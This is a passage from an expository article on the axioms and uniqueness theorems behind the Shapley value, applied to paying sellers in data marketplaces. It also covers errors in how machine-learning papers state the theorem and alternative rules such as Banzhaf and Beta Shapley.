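The bottom row is the original game, and the same method works for every other game. In the sum, a coalition $S$ earns the dividends of all the groups inside it, and $c_S$ is defined so that this total equals $U(S)$. Choosing $c_S$ doesn't change what any smaller coalition earns, because the component for $S$ pays nothing unless all of $S$ is present.

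With $n$ sellers there are $2^n-1$ dividends, one for each non-empty coalition. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* also use linear algebra to show that every game is a combination of unanimity games in exactly one way. This holds because a game is a list of $2^n-1$ numbers, and there are $2^n-1$ unanimity games, none of which is a combination of the others.

### Adding up the shares

Additivity requires each seller's payment in the original game to equal the total of that seller's payments in the components. The other three conditions already determine the component payments.

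| Component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 for B | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| −60 for A and B | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| 30 for A and C | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 30 for B and C | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| −30 for all three | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Payment** | **35** | **35** | **20** |

The same steps work for any game, so every rule that satisfies the four conditions pays seller $i$

$$\phi_i(U)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|},$$

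where the sum runs over all coalitions that contain $i$. There is only one such formula, so there is at most one such rule. The Shapley value satisfies the four conditions, so it is that rule, and averaging over orders of arrival must always give the same amounts as splitting dividends equally.

The dividend formula is often quicker to use than the marginal-contribution formula. *The Shapley value*, a chapter of Y. Narahari's lecture notes, includes a game in which player 1 can earn 300 with player 2, player 3 or both, and every other coalition earns nothing. The two pairs that include player 1 have dividends of 300 each, and the full group has a dividend of −300. Player 1 receives $150+150-100=200$, and players 2 and 3 receive $150-100=50$ each, which matches Narahari's calculation from marginal contributions.

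Each condition has its own job in the proof:

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sellers outside $T$ receive nothing from $T$'s component | Null player property |
| Sellers inside $T$ receive equal amounts | Symmetry |
| Those amounts add up to $c_T$ | Group rationality |
| The payment in $U$ is the sum of the payments in the components | Additivity |

The null player property has no direct effect on the original game, but it affects five of the six components. Additivity makes conditions about extreme cases, such as a useless file or a pair of indispensable datasets, apply to ordinary cases as well.

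Suppose a marketplace wants to pay 45, 45 and 0 because it regards C's table as an accessory. In this game, that division satisfies group rationality, symmetry and the null player property. But the marketplace also needs a rule for dividing the 30 that a buyer pays for A's counts matched to C's table. If it gives C half of that sale, half of the corresponding sale with B, and an equal share of the component for all three, C's payments add up to 20 rather than 0, which breaks additivity. If it gives C less than half of the sale with A, it either pays symmetric sellers differently or fails to distribute the whole 30. Any payment to C other than 20 leads to a violation of at least one axiom, though often in a sale that never takes place.

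The proof is persuasive only if one accepts the equal split in the unanimity game, which ignores how much data each indispensable seller supplied. A seller who thinks this split is wrong has reason to doubt the payments in every game, since each payment is a sum of shares from equal splits.

The theorem usually assumes group rationality, which requires payments to add up to exactly $U(N)$, but the notes that use linear algebra follow a proof that requires only that a rule never pay out more than $U(N)$. The proof uses the game $-U$, in which every coalition loses what it earned in $U$. When the two games are added, nobody ever earns anything, so everyone is a null player and receives zero. By additivity, the payments in $-U$ are therefore the negatives of those in $U$. The rule pays out at most $-U(N)$ in $-U$, so it pays out at least $U(N)$ in $U$. It also pays out at most $U(N)$ there,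 so it pays out exactly $U(N)$. A marketplace that promised only not to overspend would thus have to distribute everything. However, the argument relies on how the rule treats a market in which data loses money, and few sellers would care about that.

### Young's theorem: the same rule without additivity

The economist H. Peyton Young found a set of conditions without additivity that only the Shapley value satisfies. He published the result in 1985, after an earlier version in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982). He kept group rationality and symmetry, and replaced additivity and the null player property with one condition about how a seller's payment responds to changes in its contributions.

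Young called the condition strong monotonicity. If a seller's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its payment must be at least as large too. So if a store cleans up its data and adds more to every pool as a result, its payment can't fall. Young took the idea from a weaker condition, under which nobody's payment should fall if the total rises while every smaller coalition earns the same. Even the weaker condition excludes some well-known rules from cooperative game theory, including the nucleolus, as Nimrod Megiddo had shown.

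The proof needs only part of strong monotonicity. If a seller's marginal contributions are identical in two games, each game's contributions are at least as large as the other's, so the payments must be equal. Game theorists call this condition *marginality*:

$$\text{if } U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)=V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\text{ for every }S\text{ without }i,\text{ then }\phi_i(U)=\phi_i(V).$$

Under the axioms, a seller's payment may depend only on what its own data adds to each pool. Suppose A and B improve their data so much that every pool containing either of them earns 1,000 more. C still adds nothing to an empty pool and 30 to any other, so C must receive the same payment as before.

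In the running example, C's Shapley value follows from marginality, the axiom that a seller's payment depends only on what their data adds to each group of other sellers. C adds 0 to an empty pool, 30 to A, 30 to B and 30 to both. Now imagine another market with three symmetric sellers, in which one dataset earns nothing, any two earn 30 and all three earn 60. Each of these sellers also adds 0 to an empty pool and 30 to any one or two others. By symmetry and efficiency, they split the 60 equally and get 20 each, so by marginality C must also get 20.

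1. In the imagined market, group rationality and symmetry give each seller 20.
2. C adds 0, 30, 30 and 30 in the imagined market too, so by marginality C must also receive 20 in the original game.
3. A and B are symmetric in the original game and share the remaining 70, so they receive 35 each.

This argument uses no sums of games, no null players and no coalitions that lose money.

The example is easy because A and B are already symmetric. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2015) shows how to proceed when no two players are symmetric. Its example connects the game $v$ in the table below to two other games, $w$ and $z$.

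| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$: no two players are symmetric | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $w$: players 1 and 2 are symmetric | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $z$: all three are symmetric | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

We can find the payments by working back from $z$ to $v$. In $z$, everyone receives 1. Player 3 adds the same amounts in $w$ as in $z$ (0 to an empty pool, 2 to either other player alone and 1 to both together), so player 3 also receives 1 in $w$. Players 1 and 2 are symmetric in $w$, so they split the remaining 3 equally and receive 1.5 each. Player 2 adds the same amounts in $v$ as in $w$ (0 to an empty pool, 3 to player 1 alone, 2 to player 3 alone and 2 to both together), so player 2 receives 1.5 in $v$.

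A similar chain of games ending with player 3 gives that player 0.5 in $v$, and group rationality leaves 1 for player 1. The Shapley formula, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, gives the same values. For player 2 it gives $0+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac23=1.5$.

With more sellers the chain is longer, but each link works the same way. We start with a group of symmetric sellers and pick a seller $k$ from outside it. We then construct a new game in which every member of the group, now including $k$, adds what $k$ would have added in the old game. Seller $k$'s contributions stay the same, and the symmetric group has one more member. Pintér proves that such a game always exists when a rule has to cover every game, so the chain always reaches a game in which all the sellers are symmetric.

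Young's own proof uses dividends. He writes a game as a completely symmetric game minus some unanimity games, and shows by induction on the number of subtracted games that the payments must be the Shapley value. Removing the unanimity game for a group $R$ doesn't change the marginal contributions of a seller outside $R$, so by marginality that seller's payment is already known from a game with fewer subtracted games. Sellers who belong to every subtracted group are symmetric, so they split the remaining revenue equally.

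### Does marginality satisfy the critics of additivity?

The null player property and additivity together imply marginality. If seller $i$ adds the same amount to each coalition in $U$ as in $V$, it adds nothing in the difference $U-V$. The null player property then makes its payment in $U-V$ zero, so by additivity its payments in $U$ and $V$ are equal. Young therefore assumes less than Shapley did. He considers marginality much weaker than the two conditions it replaces, and "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself".

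The stronger conditions then follow from Young's. A null player has the same marginal contributions as in a game where nobody earns anything. Everyone receives zero in that game by symmetry and group rationality, so the null player also receives zero. Additivity follows because the only rule left is the Shapley value, which is additive. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, calls it surprising that Young's conditions imply additivity. If a marketplace adopts these conditions, payments calculated in separate accounts add up to those in a joint account, even if the marketplace never required this. For example, selling C's table separately to a business directory does not change A's and B's marginal contributions, so it cannot change their payments.

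In Luce and Raiffa's example, where one buyer needs the data of P and Q and another the data of Q and R, a critic of additivity may want to pay each of the three sellers ⅔. Young's theorem shows what this view implies, though it does not refute it. In both the combined game and the first buyer's game alone, P adds 1 to any pool that contains Q and nothing to any other. P deserves ½ in the first buyer's game, where R is useless and P and Q are symmetric. Anyone who wants to pay P ⅔ in the combined game must therefore say that P should earn more because R's data has found a buyer, even though P's data adds no more than before.

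That can be a reasonable argument in a negotiation, since P and R can threaten to withdraw together. But a seller in an automated market would find it hard to defend a raise on the grounds that somebody else's data had become more useful. Critics of additivity therefore have to reject a condition that is much more attractive for a data market than additivity itself.

Marginality is still open to objection because it excludes any rule that raises a seller's payment when the pool does well for reasons unrelated to that seller's contributions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) observes that Young's version emphasises individual incentives, and uses a weaker condition, constrained marginality, in a characterisation about groups that manipulate the game together. Even an equal split of the money satisfies constrained marginality, so the characterisation has to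 include the null player property separately.

### Deriving payments from the smaller pools

Both proofs so far depend on what a rule would pay in games that nobody is playing, such as the imagined market with three symmetric sellers. The economists Mas-Colell and Hart (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, avoid this by attaching a single number, the potential, to every pool, with zero for the empty one, and paying each seller the amount by which the potential would drop if it left. They prove that only one choice of potentials makes these payments add up to the pool's earnings in every game, and that the payments are then the Shapley value. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives the formula, in which a pool's potential is its earnings plus the potentials of all the pools with one seller fewer, divided by the number of sellers:

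$$P(N)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[U(N)+\sum_{i\in N}P(N\setminus\{i\})\Big].$$

In the running example, the potentials are 60, 60 and 0 for A, B and C alone, 90 for A and B together, and 75 for either A or B with C. The full pool has a potential of $(90+90+75+75)/3=110$. A and B therefore receive $110-75=35$ each, and C receives $110-90=20$.

Myerson's derivation also compares a pool only with smaller pools of the same sellers. He required that, for any two sellers, each gain or lose the same amount if the other leaves. If C left, A and B would split 60, so A would drop from 35 to 30. If A left, C would also lose 5, dropping from 20 to 15. A and B would each gain 40 if the other left. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and group rationality in every pool.

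## Is the uniqueness claim correct as machine-learning papers state it?

The theorem is correct, but some of the papers that brought the Shapley value to machine learning misstate or omit one of its conditions. Taken literally, the conditions they list determine a different rule or leave more than one possible. These errors are easy to correct and don't change any payment the researchers calculated.

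It is harder to say which games the theorem has to cover, and machine-learning papers rarely discuss this. For some plausible classes of games, the four conditions allow rules other than the Shapley value.

### A formula about the wrong seller

Jia and colleagues describe the null player property correctly in words: users with zero marginal contributions to every subset of the data receive nothing. The formula they give for it is different. For a user $i$ with payment $s_i$, it reads

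$$s_i=0\ \text{ if }\ U(S\cup\{i\})=0\ \text{ for all } S\subseteq I\setminus\{i\},$$

where $I$ is the set of all users. The condition should be $U(S\cup\{i\})=U(S)$. When a fourth firm, D, brings a useless file to the running example, A and D together still earn 60. D has changed nothing, so it is a null player, but 60 is not zero, so the printed formula does not apply to D. A marketplace that followed it could pay D for the file.

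The formula does apply to a seller whose presence reduces any pool's earnings to zero. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, call this a *nullifying* player. A seller whose corrupted records ruin any model trained on them would be an example.

Suppose A's data earn 1 alone, B's earn 0 alone, and the two together earn 0. B is nullifying, so the printed condition gives it 0. B adds 0 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins after A. The Shapley value averages these contributions, so it gives B −½ and A ½, which violates the printed condition. Equal division, which gives each of $n$ sellers $U(N)/n$, satisfies the condition because it pays both sellers 0.

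René van den Brink (2007) proved that equal division is the only rule that satisfies group rationality, symmetry, additivity and this condition on nullifying players. An earlier version, *Null or Zero Players* (van den Brink, 2004), calls them "zero players" and applies the result to auctions.

The proof is similar to that of Shapley's theorem, but it splits $U$ into different component games. In the component for each coalition $T$, $T$ earns $U(T)$ and every other coalition, including larger ones, earns nothing. These games add up to $U$. In the running example, the component for A and C earns 90 for that pair and 0 for every other coalition.

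1. B is nullifying in this component, because every pool that contains B earns nothing. B receives 0.
2. A and C are symmetric, and the full pool earns 0, so they must share 0 equally.
3. The same happens in every other component except the one for the full pool. There all three sellers are symmetric and split 90 equally.

Each seller receives 30 regardless of what the smaller pools could earn. Researchers who choose the Shapley value want those potential earnings to affect the payments.

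Casajus and Huettner add a third variant. They call a player *dummifying* if any pool containing it earns only the sum of what its members would earn alone. If such a player must receive its stand-alone earnings, the only rule left is equal surplus division, which pays everyone their stand-alone earnings and splits the remainder equally. In the running example, the stand-alone earnings total 120, so the remainder is −30 and each seller receives 10 less than it would earn alone.

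| Kind of seller in the condition | What that seller must receive | Only rule left | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null: adds nothing to any pool | 0 | Shapley value | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Nullifying: every pool with it earns 0 | 0 | Equal division | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Dummifying: every pool with it earns its members' stand-alone total | Its stand-alone earnings | Equal surplus division | 50 | 50 | −10 |

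The other three conditions are the same in every row, so when only one condition changes, C can go from receiving 20 to owing 10.

Game theorists make this kind of slip too. Casajus and Huettner remark that paying everyone nothing satisfies all their conditions for equal surplus division except group rationality. But it also fails their condition on dummifying players, since a dummifying player with stand-alone earnings of 60 must receive 60. Paying each seller its stand-alone earnings would have been a correct example.

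### How far the formula spread

The formula appears in the version of Jia and colleagues' paper that carries the notice of the 2019 conference proceedings, so it seems to have passed review. Their nearest-neighbour paper from the same year repeats it in terms of sellers and a buyer. *A Marketplace for Trading AI Models based on Blockchain and Incentives* (2021), by a different group, also includes it, after a similar sentence about users who make zero marginal contributions.

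Ghorbani and Zou (2019), *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) and *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* state the condition correctly. The error looks like a misprint that a few papers passed on, rather than a misunderstanding across the field. All these researchers calculate payments from the Shapley formula, which doesn't depend on how they write the condition.

The wording would matter if a marketplace copied it into a contract. If extra data never lowers earnings, a nullifying seller can exist only when every pool earns zero, because the full pool includes that seller and no smaller pool can earn more. The printed condition then applies only when there is no money to divide, when group rationality and symmetry already give everyone nothing. The clause would therefore not protect the other sellers from sharing revenue with D, whose file is useless.

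### Three conditions instead of four

Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) make a different mistake in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*. A theorem in their appendix describes the Shapley value as the unique valuation function that satisfies symmetry, the null player property and additivity. They then list group rationality, which they call efficiency, as an additional desirable property.

A rule that pays everyone nothing satisfies all three conditions, because identical sellers receive the same amount, useless sellers receive nothing, and zero plus zero is zero. Under the theorem as printed, a marketplace could keep the entire 90 and call its payments fair. A footnote in the main text of the same paper lists all four conditions, so the authors evidently knew the full version.

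Ghorbani and Zou's 2019 proposition is closer to correct because its arbitrary constant can be zero, which covers the case where nobody gets paid. It is still false. One counterexample is leave-one-out, which pays each seller the amount that would be lost if that seller alone left.

- **Null player property:** a seller who adds nothing to any pool can leave without any loss, so it receives 0.
- **Symmetry:** the loss is the same for two sellers who contribute identically.
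- **Additivity:** the loss across two sales is the sum of the losses in each.

In the running example, leave-one-out pays the sellers 0, 0 and 30, which is not a constant multiple of the Shapley payments of 35, 35 and 20. Ghorbani and Zou mention leave-one-out just before they list their conditions, and reject it because, they write, it does not satisfy the conditions for equitable valuation. But it satisfies all three conditions they list and fails only group rationality, which is not on the list.

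Paying each seller what its data earn alone also satisfies the three conditions, and gives 60, 60 and 0. Many rules satisfy these conditions because, without group rationality, the members of a coalition must still receive equal amounts from its dividend (as defined in the proof of Shapley's theorem), but these amounts need not add up to the dividend.

A marketplace can therefore choose one fraction for single sellers, another for pairs and another for groups of three. Even if the rule must scale in proportion to the money, this leaves one free number for each group size, whereas the proposition allows only one in total.

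| Rule | Fraction of a single seller's dividend | Fraction of a pair's dividend, per member | Fraction of a trio's dividend, per member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand-alone earnings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | 35 | 35 | 20 |

Group rationality forces the fractions in the last row because it requires the members' shares of each dividend to add up to the whole dividend. The choice of method affects the ranking of the datasets as well as the scale of the payments. Leave-one-out ranks C above A and B, while the Shapley value ranks C below them, so even a researcher who only wants to rank datasets needs a reason to prefer one method.

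The confusion may come from how game theorists count the conditions. Ghorbani and Zou call their three conditions mathematically equivalent to Shapley's. But one of Shapley's conditions combines the null player property with the requirement to pay out the total, and anyone who reads it as the null player property alone omits that requirement.

Kwon, Rivas and Zou (2021), in *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values*, also name only symmetry, the null player property and additivity in their main text. The textbook *A Course in Game Theory* by Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), which is in their reference list, uses the same three conditions, but it defines a value as a function that divides exactly $U(N)$ in every game. This definition includes group rationality, so the three conditions are enough. Ghorbani and colleagues can't use this defence, because they present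 the full payout as a further property of the Shapley value.

The difference has practical consequences for Ghorbani and colleagues' own proposal, distributional Shapley. It gives a data point its average Shapley value over many random datasets drawn from the same population, so that a broker can quote a price without seeing the buyer's data. They show that it keeps symmetry, the null player property and additivity, but that the values add up to the total only on average. The payments for a particular pool can be more or less than the revenue. This is not strictly a counterexample to their theorem, which is about a fixed dataset, but a marketplace using such prices would have to cover any shortfall.

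Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, state the theorem in full. They describe the Shapley value as the only valuation method that meets a list of fairness conditions and makes the scores add up to $U(N)$. They explain that without the last requirement, a whole family of rules called semivalues qualifies, including leave-one-out. Their list uses the stronger dummy condition, which excludes paying everyone nothing.

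Tian and colleagues also explain why machine-learning researchers readily drop group rationality. The requirement comes from settings where people can transfer the total among themselves, as with profits. Nobody needs to distribute a model's validation accuracy, so several researchers consider the requirement less relevant to scoring data.

### One sale is not enough

Even with all four conditions, the theorem is about a rule that covers many games, but some papers write as if it were about a single payment. Luo and colleagues, for example, describe a buyer who pays one reward for data from several owners, then call the Shapley value the "unique allocation of payment" that meets the requirements.

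Suppose A's data earn 1 alone, B's earn 2 alone, and together they earn 4. The Shapley value pays A the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5, and B the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. But if this is the only game that the rule has to cover, any other division of the 4 also passes:

- Group rationality holds as long as the two payments add up to 4.
- Symmetry does not apply, because A and B contribute different amounts.
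- The null player property does not apply, because both sellers add something.
- Additivity does not apply, because there is no other game to add.

A could receive 4 and B nothing, or the other way round. If B complains that 2.5 is too little, the marketplace can reply only that a rule that paid B more would break one of the conditions in some other game, because other divisions of this payment are mathematically possible. How convincing that reply is depends on which other games B thinks the rule should cover.

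Whether the uniqueness claim is correct depends on the class of games, as the table shows. A game is *monotone* if adding data never lowers earnings, and *strictly monotone* if every seller raises the earnings of every pool it joins.

| Games that the rule must cover | Do the four conditions leave only the Shapley value? | Another rule that passes |
|---|---|---|
| All games | Yes | None |
| One game only | No, unless symmetry and the null player property happen to settle it | Any division of the total, if no sellers are symmetric or null |
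| One game, its subgames, and their sums and differences | Yes | None |
| All monotone games | Yes | None |
| All strictly monotone games | No | Half Shapley value, half equal division |
| All games worth only 0 or 1 | Yes | None |
| All monotone games worth only 0 or 1 | No | An equal split among the sellers who are not null |

### Building a class from a single game

Abraham Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the four conditions leave only the Shapley value even on a small class of games. The class contains one game, its *subgames*, and every game one can make by adding and subtracting these. In a subgame, only some of the sellers count. For a data market, it describes what each pool would earn if the marketplace discarded the data of all the other sellers.

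In the example with earnings of 1, 2 and 4, if the marketplace discards B's data, any pool with A earns 1 and B is a null player, so A receives 1 and B receives 0. If it discards A's data instead, B receives 2 and A receives 0. Subtracting these two games from the original leaves one in which either seller alone earns 0 and the two together earn 1. A and B are symmetric in that game, so they get ½ each. By additivity, A receives $1+0+\tfrac12=1.5$ and B receives $0+2+\tfrac12=2.5$.

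This is the dividend calculation again, and it works for any number of sellers because the component for each coalition can always be obtained by adding and subtracting subgames. Neyman's result resolves much of B's complaint, because anyone who accepts the four conditions for this sale, for the same sale with some sellers missing, and for combinations of these must accept 2.5 for B.

The subgames are realistic, since sellers do leave, but the combinations are the weak point. In the running example, the component for A and B is a game in which holding both sets of pedestrian counts loses 60. Neyman also showed that a condition he called strong positivity can replace additivity. Pintér describes it as strong monotonicity, the condition in Young's theorem.

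### When data overlap but never hurt

The Shapley value is unique even if the rule doesn't have to cover games that lose money. Pintér notes that Shapley's conditions also determine the value uniquely on the class of monotone games. The running example is monotone, and one can find its payments without any negative sums by moving the negative dividends to the other side of the equation.

Suppose a second buyer pays 60 for the data of A and B together, and a third pays 30 for the data of all three sellers. For every pool, the three buyers pay the same total as four simpler buyers would: one who pays 60 for A's data, one who pays 60 for B's, one who pays 30 for A's and C's together, and one who pays 30 for B's and C's together. The full pool, for example, earns 180 either way.

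| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from the four simpler buyers | 75 | 75 | 30 | 180 |
| Payments from the second and third buyers | 40 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| **Difference: payments from the original buyer** | **35** | **35** | **20** | **90** |

The null player property, symmetry and group rationality determine the first two rows, and additivity determines the third. Every buyer pays a positive amount, and extra data never lowers any buyer's payment.

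Papers on data markets usually credit the uniqueness theorem to Shapley's 1953 paper. According to Pradeep Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975), Shapley proved it there for superadditive games, in which two separate groups never earn less by joining than they earn apart. Data markets often aren't superadditive. In the running example, A and B earn 60 each apart but only 60 together. A paper that cites only the 1953 theorem for this example, or for any market where sellers' data overlap this much, is relying on a theorem that doesn't cover it. Dubey proved uniqueness for all games, including these.

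### When every seller adds something

A marketplace might narrow the class of monotone games to the strictly monotone ones if it screens out useless files in advance and expects every remaining dataset to help at least slightly. Pintér points out that Shapley's conditions do not single out one rule for these games.

No seller is null in a strictly monotone game, so the null player property never applies. Equal division satisfies the other three conditions, and so does any fixed mixture of equal division and the Shapley value. In the game with earnings of 1, 2 and 4, equal division pays 2 and 2, and a half-and-half mixture pays 1.75 and 2.25. The mixture distributes the full amount, pays symmetric sellers equally, and gives the same totals whether or not the marketplace merges two accounts.

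This loophole allows payments that few people would call fair. Suppose A's data earn 100 alone, B's earn 1 alone, and together they earn 101. B adds 1 whether or not A takes part. The Shapley value pays B 1, while the half-and-half mixture pays it 25.75. If B's data added nothing, the null player property would apply and B would get 0, so a marketplace that used the mixture would reward sellers just for adding more than nothing.

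One could reply that no screening is perfect, so the rule should also cover files that turn out to be useless. The class then includes the other monotone games again, and the mixture no longer satisfies the axioms. The marketplace cannot fix this by using the mixture for strictly monotone games and the Shapley value for the rest. Adding a game with a null seller to a strictly monotone game gives a strictly monotone game, and the payments for the combined game no longer equal the sum of the payments for the two separate games.

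Young's conditions, which replace additivity and the null player property with marginality, solve the problem without enlarging the class of games. In the earlier game, A earns 1 alone, B earns 2 alone, and the two earn 4 together, so A adds 1 to an empty pool and 2 to B. A adds the same amounts in a market where each seller earns 1 alone and the two earn 3 together. The sellers in that market are symmetric, so each receives 1.5. By marginality, A must also receive 1.5 in the original game, which leaves 2.5 for B. Both games are strictly monotone, so the argument stays within the class.

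The same argument rules out paying B 25.75 in the other example. B adds 1 to every pool, just as it would in a market where each seller earns 1 alone and the two earn 2 together. By symmetry, B receives 1 in that market, so it must also receive 1 in the example.

Pintér proves that only the Shapley value satisfies Young's conditions on a class of games that contains every game used in his chains of comparisons. These games ensure that an outsider can always join a symmetric group without changing the outsider's marginal contributions. He shows that the classes of monotone and strictly monotone games meet this requirement. So does the class of concave games, in which a seller adds less to a larger pool, as one would expect when data overlap.

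Pintér's theorem treats these properties separately. It does not cover the narrower class with both, which is the relevant one for a marketplace that expects more data always to help, but by less and less.

Superadditive games fail Pintér's test when there are more than three sellers, but a different proof shows that the Shapley value is still the only rule that meets Young's conditions for these games. So failing the test doesn't show that another rule meets them. Pintér recommends checking each class of games separately.

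### One test question at a time

Machine-learning researchers often measure a model's success on a single test item. Tian and colleagues, for example, use a function that equals 1 if the model labels one validation item correctly and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call games whose values are all 0 or 1 *simple games*, and usually study them as models of voting.

Dubey showed that Shapley's conditions determine the payments even in this class, where additivity seems useless because two games worth 1 add up to a game worth 2, which is outside the class. The trick is to use games that are never worth 1 for the same pool. Suppose getting an item right is worth one point, and the model does so if it has C's data together with A's or B's.

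1. Consider another item, X, that the model gets right with exactly B's and C's data and wrong once A's data join.
2. An item that needs B and C, whether or not A is present, is worth the same to every pool as X plus an item that needs all three. The payments for the first are 0, ½ and ½, and those for the last are ⅓ each. X therefore pays −⅓ to A and 1/6 each to B and C.
3. The original item is worth the same as X plus an item that needs A and C, which pays ½, 0 and ½. Adding the two gives 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and ⅔ to C.

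These are the Shapley values. Every game in the calculation is worth only 0 or 1.

The argument depends on X, where A's data do harm. Dubey found that the conditions no longer determine a unique rule if the class contains only monotone simple games. In any such game where some pool succeeds, the full pool is worth 1. The sum of two of these games gives the full pool a worth of 2, so it is outside the class and additivity never applies to them. An equal split among the sellers who are not null also meets the conditions, and it would pay A, B and C ⅓ each for the original item.

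Dubey restored uniqueness for monotone simple games by changing one of the conditions. In place of additivity he used what game theorists now call the transfer condition:

$$\phi(U\vee V)+\phi(U\wedge V)=\phi(U)+\phi(V).$$

$U\vee V$ is worth 1 if at least one of the two games is, and $U\wedge V$ is worth 1 if both are. For the original item, let $U$ need A and C, and let $V$ need B and C. Then $U\vee V$ is the item itself and $U\wedge V$ needs all three sellers. The payments for the item are therefore

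$$(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)+(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)-(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)=(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac23).$$

Whether a data market needs the transfer condition depends on whether a seller's data can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which they can. Tian and colleagues model each training example as either good or bad for a given item. A good example sometimes corrects the answer and never spoils it, and a bad one does the reverse. They report that real examples seldom violate this assumption. A game like X fits it, with B and C as good sellers and A as a bad one, so it is reasonable to expect a payment rule to cover such a game.

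A buyer who pays for accuracy pays for many test items at once, so the score can take values other than 0 and 1. If the buyer pays the same amount for each additional correct answer, additivity extends the rule to the whole test, because each seller's payment for the test is the sum of their payments for the separate items.

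## Which rules result when an axiom is dropped or replaced?

A marketplace that rejects one of the four conditions can use an existing rule. Game theorists have worked out which rules remain when group rationality or symmetry is dropped. They also have an older alternative to the Shapley value, the core, which is the set of revenue splits under which no group of sellers would earn more by leaving.

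### Payments that need not add up

Suppose a rule no longer has to pay out exactly $U(N)$. It must still satisfy symmetry, additivity (including rescaling) and the dummy condition, the stronger form of the null player property. The rules that remain are called *semivalues*. Dubey and colleagues characterised them in 1981: a semivalue is an average of a seller's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the pool,

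$$\phi_i(U)=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}p_k\,\bar\Delta_i(k),\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}p_k=1,$$

where $\bar\Delta_i(k)$ is seller $i$'s average marginal contribution to pools of $k$ other sellers. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight, $1/n$.

In the running example, A adds 60 to the empty pool, 45 on average to a pool of one, and nothing to a pool of two. For C, the corresponding figures are 0, 30 and 30. Under a semivalue, each seller receives a weighted average of its three figures, so choosing a semivalue means choosing the three weights.

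| Rule | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone earnings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 2/3 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 52 | 52 | 10 | 114 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 97.5 |
| **Shapley value** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **35** | **35** | **20** | **90** |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 1/15 | 4/15 | 2/3 | 16 | 16 | 28 | 60 |
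| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The Banzhaf value pays each seller what it adds, on average, to a pool in which a separate coin flip decides whether each of the other sellers is included.

Only the Shapley row totals 90. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game must be the same rule. The Shapley value is therefore the only semivalue a marketplace can use if it has to pay out exactly what it received.

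The totals can be much further off than in this example. Under the Banzhaf value, each member of a group of $m$ indispensable sellers receives $1/2^{m-1}$ of the money, because that is the chance that all the others are present. Two such sellers receive half each, as under the Shapley value. If ten sellers are all indispensable to a 90,000-dollar model, each receives about 176 dollars, and more than 88,000 dollars is left undistributed.

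### The case for Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley

The researchers who propose these rules want to rank training examples, mostly to find bad ones, and they worry that noise makes the rankings unreliable. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, trained a neural network on small labelled photographs with stochastic gradient descent, which processes the data in random batches, so two runs on the same data give different models and different scores. They valued 20 images, 5 of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, too low for the rankings to identify the mislabelled images reliably.

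*Data Banzhaf: A Robust Data Valuation Framework for Machine Learning* compares semivalues by how much the scores can change before their rankings do. It defines a rule's *safety margin* as the smallest change to the scores that could reverse the order of two examples, given that the true scores separate the two by at least some fixed amount at every pool size. The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues.

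Leave-one-out ranks two examples by comparing two scores, one without the first example and one without the second, so an error in either can reverse the order. The Shapley value uses every pool, but it gives a lot of weight to each very small and each very large pool because there are few of them. The Banzhaf value weights all pools equally, so no single score has much influence, and it also resists some kinds of copying.

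Kwon and Zou give more weight to small pools, because adding one example to a large pool changes the model so little that noise hides the effect. They flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in datasets of 200. Mislabelled examples contributed clearly less than clean ones in small pools, but the difference disappeared in pools of more than about 150. Their rule has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting both to 1 gives the Shapley value, raising $\alpha$ gives more weight to small pools, and raising $\beta$ moves the rule towards leave-one-out.

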